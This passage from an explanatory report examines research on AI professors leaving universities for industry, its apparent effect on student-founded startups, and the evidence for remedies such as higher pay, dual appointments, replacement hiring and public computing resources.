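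Research on where people join AI startups provides some indirect evidence. Hong, Hsu and Subramanian (2024), in *The Evolution of U.S. Entrepreneurial and Innovation Ecosystems in Artificial Intelligence*, followed 180,138 inventors with AI patents from 2001 to 2018. Inventors were more likely to move to a startup in areas whose patents they had cited and where more computer scientists worked. New venture capital activity in an area made no clear difference. This suggests that knowledge matters more than nearby investors to inventors choosing where to join a startup, though a personal introduction could still help a founder raise money.

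### Companies' demand for graduates

The professors' departures might be a sign that companies wanted AI talent from a particular university. If those companies also recruited its students with high salaries, fewer students would found startups. Gofman and Jin doubt that recruiters would need four to six years to notice a promising university. They also note that the effect is strongest at top departments, which recruiters already knew. But companies may recruit most heavily at those departments. Without data on graduates' jobs or salary offers, this explanation remains the least tested.

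Later research shows that large firms' hiring can hurt startups without involving professors. Bessen, Poege and Röttger (2024), in *Competing for Talent*, studied job advertisements for about 141,000 American startups in all industries. Where large firms' share of local advertisements was one standard deviation higher, startups offered managers, technical staff and salespeople 5 to 10 percent more pay. The expected number of jobs a startup advertised, which the study used to measure growth, was 36 percent lower.

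To test for causation, Bessen and colleagues predicted each large firm's local hiring from its growth in other places. Their result supports Gofman's broader concern about large technology firms, but the harm to startups comes from the higher cost of employees rather than the loss of teachers. They also found that startups in businesses similar to the large firms' suffered less, apparently because they benefited from the firms' knowledge.

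### The knowledge-transfer explanation

Gofman and Jin's explanation is that students learn less advanced AI when professors leave. This fits their findings that the effects are stronger for deep-learning professors and leading departments, and that early departures reduce the number of founders more than later ones. General skills such as leadership wouldn't explain why deep-learning professors matter more than other AI professors.

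They also found that better-educated founders raised more money. In series-A rounds, startups founded by people with bachelor's degrees raised $9.25 million on average, compared with $12.36 million for master's degrees, $16.11 million for PhDs and $19.78 million for professors. But more able people may be more likely to get a PhD, and investors may value the degree as a mark of ability.

The study doesn't measure learning directly. Gofman and Jin don't know which courses students took, who supervised them or whether their startups used methods a departed professor had taught. A degree from a department that had lost its best-known researchers might impress investors less even if the students had learned just as much.

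### What AI founders need

Newer studies also find that technical experience helps people start companies when AI advances, but they don't show that this experience has to come from professors. In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2026) studied the job histories of about 950,000 American LinkedIn users. After the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, people with research or engineering experience in industries highly exposed to AI became 58 percent more likely to found a first company in a given year, relative to the usual rate, while people without such experience showed no change. The same contrast appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

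Yan and Zhou define research experience broadly enough to include ordinary engineers and software developers. The effect was largest for people with 5 to 14 years of experience, and after ChatGPT it was close to zero for those with less than five. The founders in Gofman and Jin's study typically started their companies soon after graduating, so most of them would have had less than five years of experience. The skills that helped the founders in Yan and Zhou's study may have come largely from work.

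Evidence from China suggests that local expertise still matters even when AI tools are easy to use. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, divided the country into areas of about five square kilometres and compared areas in the same city with and without earlier AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, areas with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Patents in other fields had no comparable effect.

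The additional firms were all small, with smaller founding teams and a higher share of first-time founders. Many were in retail or business services and used AI rather than developing it. Cai and colleagues therefore show that AI can make it easier to start a company, but they measured expertise in the neighbourhood, not what the founders themselves knew.

### Gofman's advice to founders in 2026

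In his 2026 interview with The Jerusalem Post, Gofman told would-be founders that if they have imagination and will, "AI can give you the rest". He said AI tools can write good code, so founders can test several ideas cheaply and give up less of their company when they first raise money. The newspaper published the article in cooperation with a group that supports the Hebrew University, and his remarks were more encouragement to students than a research finding.

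Taken literally, the advice conflicts with his conclusion that founders need deep AI knowledge of their own. If an AI system supplied everything except imagination and will, founders would not need that knowledge.

The two positions are compatible if the technology has changed what founders need. The study covers people who graduated by 2018, when founders building an AI product often had to train their own neural network. Many founders can now build on an existing model, though a company that develops new AI methods may still need the specialised knowledge that Gofman and Jin emphasised. Yan and Zhou's results suggest that technical experience remained an advantage after ChatGPT's release. Gofman still sees a role for teachers, since in the same interview he urged universities to have instructors mentor students developing prototypes.

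The classes of 2022 and 2023 could help show whether AI can now replace what the departed professors would have taught. These students graduated four to six years after the large waves of departures in 2017 and 2018, and they entered the job market around the time ChatGPT appeared. If AI can replace that teaching, the universities those professors left should not have produced fewer AI founders from these classes.

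## Evidence on the proposed remedies

Universities and governments could respond to the AI brain drain by paying professors more to stay, giving them more computing power, letting them work part-time for companies, or hiring replacements. Gofman has reported results on part-time work and replacements, while others proposed higher pay and more computing power. The evidence on all four is much thinner than the evidence that departures reduce students' startups.

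### Paying professors to stay

Gofman and Jin wrote that the pay gap makes it "virtually impossible" for universities to retain the most sought-after professors. They quoted Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, who said universities and governments could never match private salaries.

A government could probably have closed the 2021 pay gap at the top, which was about $1.5 million a year. Paying that much extra to 60 professors, about a tenth of the AI faculty at the universities in Gofman and Jin's study, would have cost roughly $90 million a year. But companies can raise their offers in response. Meta's reported $250 million package for one researcher comes to $62.5 million a year, more than two-thirds of that $90 million.

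Higher salaries would also do little to keep professors who want to start companies. In Gofman and Jin's count, founders made up 29 percent of departures, and their startups raised $23 million on average in less than two years.

Johns Hopkins University plans to spend $2 billion over five years on a data science and AI institute, enrol 750 PhD students and hire more than 100 tenure-track professors, Sternlicht reported. Hundreds of people applied for the professorships, even though the university had recently cut 2,000 workers after losing $800 million in federal funding. The applications suggest that many people still want academic jobs in AI, but they don't show whether the new professors will stay.

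Akcigit and colleagues argue that universities that can't match the offers their best researchers get must reconsider how they spend money, reward researchers and manage staff. In their March 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, first published in Nature, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier go further and urge universities to stay out of a "compensation arms race". They want universities to raise the pay of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and to limit pay growth for prominent professors. They propose that universities attract researchers by offering intellectual freedom and protection from political and corporate interference, and that they count public service, such as advising governments or maintaining free software, towards tenure.

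Sanders and Schneier support this with studies finding that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for roughly 20 percent less than companies that don't. That discount is too small to keep the best-paid researchers at universities. Someone who could earn $1.94 million in industry, the threshold for the top 1 percent in 2021, would still expect about $1.55 million, or four times the academic threshold. The discount may matter more to researchers whose outside offers are closer to a professor's salary. But the studies compare jobs within industry, so a company can gain the same advantage by letting its researchers publish.

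Sanders and Schneier also think that companies overvalue individual stars. They cite research showing that papers by larger teams have more impact and that Nobel laureates now publish with larger teams than before. But even a team that produces the best research may depend on one senior person to teach its methods to students. Gofman and Jin found the clearest harm when tenured professors left leading departments, which suggests that some individuals are hard to replace.

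The proposal to raise junior pay is better targeted, because researchers under 40 leave for industry far more often than older ones, but a realistic raise would be small compared with what companies offer. PhD students live on about $40,000 a year, and one at the University of Chicago recently dropped out to take a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, according to Sternlicht.

Some professors turn down much higher pay. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Fortune that he had received many industry offers but put his university work first. Luís Amaral of Northwestern University objected to AI companies' conduct and feared their strategies would harm society. All the academics Fortune interviewed remained committed to their university posts, so the article cannot show how common such views are among professors who receive offers.

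### Dual appointments and leaves

A professor with a dual appointment can earn a company salary and use the company's equipment while continuing to teach. 张 reported that Joey Gonzalez, the Berkeley computer scientist, described an ideal cycle in which academics gain technical experience in industry and then bring it back to their students.

Gofman reported in 2021 that dual appointments led to worse outcomes than full departures. He argued that a second job distracts professors from teaching and that the university can't hire a full-time replacement while they still hold their posts. He also said the most prominent professors are the most likely to get dual appointments, so students may lose more when these professors cut back.

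This last point makes the comparison hard to interpret. If famous professors tend to leave partly and less famous ones entirely, students could be worse off under dual appointments even if the arrangement does some good. A university could not use the result to decide how to respond when a company tries to hire one of its best professors. Allowing a dual appointment could be better than losing the professor entirely, but worse than refusing one if the refusal persuades the professor to turn the company down.

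Gofman and Jin suggest that dual appointments could encourage departures. They think the money available to startups will attract many AI professors, "especially if they can keep a tenured position at the university". A professor who can return to a secure job risks less by starting a company, so the arrangement may draw away people who would otherwise have stayed. They also note that students may not know a professor has left if the professor keeps a university affiliation. Some may therefore enrol to study with a professor who now teaches very little.

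Gofman gave no estimate or margin of error for the result. The July 2022 manuscript and its appendix don't test dual appointments and full departures separately, and the abstract of the Gofman and Jin article published in 2024 doesn't mention the comparison. If dual appointments are worse, the study's main estimate overstates the harm from a full departure, because its departure rate gives both the same weight.

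The blocked post is the easiest to fix of the problems Gofman named. A university could reduce the professor's salary in line with the hours worked and use the savings to help pay for another teacher. This would not help with distraction, and half a salary may not attract a comparable expert.

Companies may also have become less willing to share professors with universities. Bari, one of the professors who think dual appointments have become rarer, attributed the decline to companies offering millions of dollars for full-time work.

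A temporary leave is simpler if the professor comes back. A Google spokesman told Metz (2019) that many professors had worked at the company and then returned to their universities, but he gave no number. He also said Google hosted more than 30 visiting faculty a year.

Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI laboratories to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and return to working with graduate students on very limited equipment. His forecast is consistent with Akcigit and colleagues' finding that 70 percent of movers were still in industry after five years, though those movers included new PhDs who had no post to return to.

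Leiter Reports noted that Ben Levinstein's leave at Anthropic became permanent, but for many of the others on leave, it is too early to tell whether they will return. Leaves can cause the same staffing problem as dual appointments, because a university that expects a professor back has to keep the post open. A firm return date would at least limit how long students go without a permanent teacher.

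### Hiring replacements

If professors' departures hurt startups because students learn less about advanced AI, hiring equally knowledgeable replacements should undo much of the harm. Gofman reported evidence for this in 2021. He found no measurable effect on the number of startups when a professor left entirely and the university hired a replacement with similar credentials. The harm was greater when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university. The finding about lower-ranked universities was already in the study's first draft, which Metz described in 2019.

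It is hard to see why hiring a less experienced professor would do more harm than leaving the post empty. Universities that could hire only less experienced people may already have been in decline, while those that could attract someone equally experienced had successful AI groups. The university's strength would then explain both the quality of the replacement and the number of startups. Gofman may also have compared departures followed by a less experienced hire with the average departure, including those where the university hired someone equally experienced.

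The finding of "no measurable effect" may also reflect small numbers. The study had only 141 full departures over 15 years, and the number of professors replaced by someone of similar standing must have been smaller. Gofman's essay doesn't give their number, and an estimate based on a few dozen cases could miss a substantial loss.

Neither replacement result appears in the July 2022 manuscript, its appendix, or the abstract of the published article. The sample of student startups also more than doubled after Gofman wrote the essay, which could have changed the results. The replacement results fit the knowledge-transfer explanation, but they are much weaker evidence than the finding that early departures of tenured professors reduce startups.

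Hiring a good replacement may prevent the harm at one university, but if the replacement is a tenured professor from another university, that university then has a vacancy. Gofman and Jin's departure rate would not include this loss, because it counts only moves to companies. To increase the total number of AI professors, universities must recruit from abroad, from industry or from among new PhDs.

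New PhDs are not scarce. According to 2022 figures that Sternlicht cites, US universities awarded 4,854 PhDs in AI-related areas of mathematics and computer science, about 20 percent more than in 2014. About 70 percent of such graduates took private-sector jobs in 2023. The remaining 30 percent would be roughly 1,450 people a year, compared with the 40 professors who left in 2018 by Gofman and Jin's count. Many of these graduates may not want a faculty job or be able to get one, but the shortage seems to be more of experienced professors than of potential applicants.

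New PhDs usually start as untenured assistant professors, the kind of replacement Gofman found insufficient. They can become experts with time, so this remedy may work slowly if companies don't hire them first. Departments also need to grow. At the University of Chicago, applications to the computer science PhD programme have risen by about 12 percent in the past few years, and its chair told Fortune that he feels pressure to hire more faculty.

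### Academic compute

Giving university researchers more computing power to train and study AI models would address one of the reasons other than higher pay that Gofman and Jin give for professors' departures. The News International reported that Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worries about the AI laboratories' computing power and data, as well as the money professors could make when these companies go public.

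The main US proposal is the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. *AI's Brain Drain*, from the newsletter Technically Optimistic, reports that Microsoft donated $20 million in computing credits to the resource and compares this sum to a star researcher's salary. In 2024 the Create AI Act, a bill to establish the resource in law, had support from both parties and was awaiting a vote in Congress.

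The National Science Foundation is also funding a computing facility at the University of Texas at Austin, which will cost $457 million over ten years. In *Building the AI-Forward Research University*, Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it the largest academic computing commitment in US history and estimate that one of the largest cloud companies now spends as much in a few weeks.

The figures in Sanders and Schneier's essay imply an even larger difference. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and Sanders and Schneier expected the total to rise to $650 billion in 2026. At that rate, each company would spend an average of about $445 million a day, nearly the ten-year cost of the Texas facility. Company researchers can't use all of the capacity this money buys, because much of it serves customers.

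| Commitment | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing facility at the University of Texas at Austin | $457 million | 10 years | $46 million |
| Microsoft's credits for the National AI Research Resource | $20 million | One donation | – |
| Google's support for academic research | More than $250 million | 2005–2019 | About $17 million |
| Meta's reported offer to one researcher | $250 million | 4 years | $62.5 million |
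| Expected AI spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $650 billion | 2026 | $650 billion |

Public programmes can still do useful work if they don't try to match the companies. Researchers at two Swiss technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to build a language model called Apertus. They made public its code, training data, development process and weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. They designed it to be trustworthy enough for industry and public administration, and did not try to compete with the most advanced models. This kind of project could attract professors who want to study how models work, but those who want to build the most capable ones would still have a reason to leave.

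The evidence that academic compute keeps professors is mostly testimony. Gonzalez cites research resources in doubting that his colleagues will return, and 张 says the need for expensive computing power has been the constant reason for departures since companies began hiring AI professors about 15 years ago. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites the International AI Safety Report, which names unequal access to compute as the largest cause of the divide in AI research and development. But unequal access could leave universities behind in research without causing professors to leave.

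Sanmi Koyejo's move from Stanford to Meta suggests that good research opportunities at a university are not always enough to keep a professor there. Before he left, a PhD student he supervised had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source language model. One case can't show whether more computing power would have changed his decision. A better test would be to follow professors who received large public computing grants and similar applicants who narrowly missed out, and compare how many in each group left over the next few years.

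Universities cannot buy some of what companies offer researchers. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier 2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar, academics who stayed at their universities, note that people inside the labs can use models months before the public can. They cite OpenAI's figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by its median researcher. A university with more chips would still lack these models unless the companies shared them.

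### Use in policy reports

The National Security Commission on AI, RAND and the Center for a New American Security must have used early drafts of the study in the reports that Gofman mentioned in June 2021. The first draft contained the result on replacements from lower-ranked universities.

Stanford's AI Index has used Gofman and Jin's measure of departures from universities. The measure can help policymakers track the size of the brain drain, but it doesn't show which remedy would reduce it.

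Economists have disagreed about how much the loss of startups matters. Joshua Graff Zivin of the University of California, San Diego, told Metz that students who don't found companies may work in AI in other ways. If they do equally valuable work for existing employers, there is less reason to spend public money to keep their professors. Scott Stern of MIT argued for investment in what he called "the seed corn", meaning the education of the next generation. His argument doesn't depend on startups, since students who join existing companies also need teachers.

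Some who cite the study claim more than it found. The Linux Foundation cites Gofman and Jin in arguing that each departure removes the person who would have trained the next ten researchers, so the damage compounds from one generation of students to the next. Gofman and Jin did not measure how many researchers a professor would have trained. They also looked only at departures in the six years before students graduated, too short a period to show whether the harm compounds.
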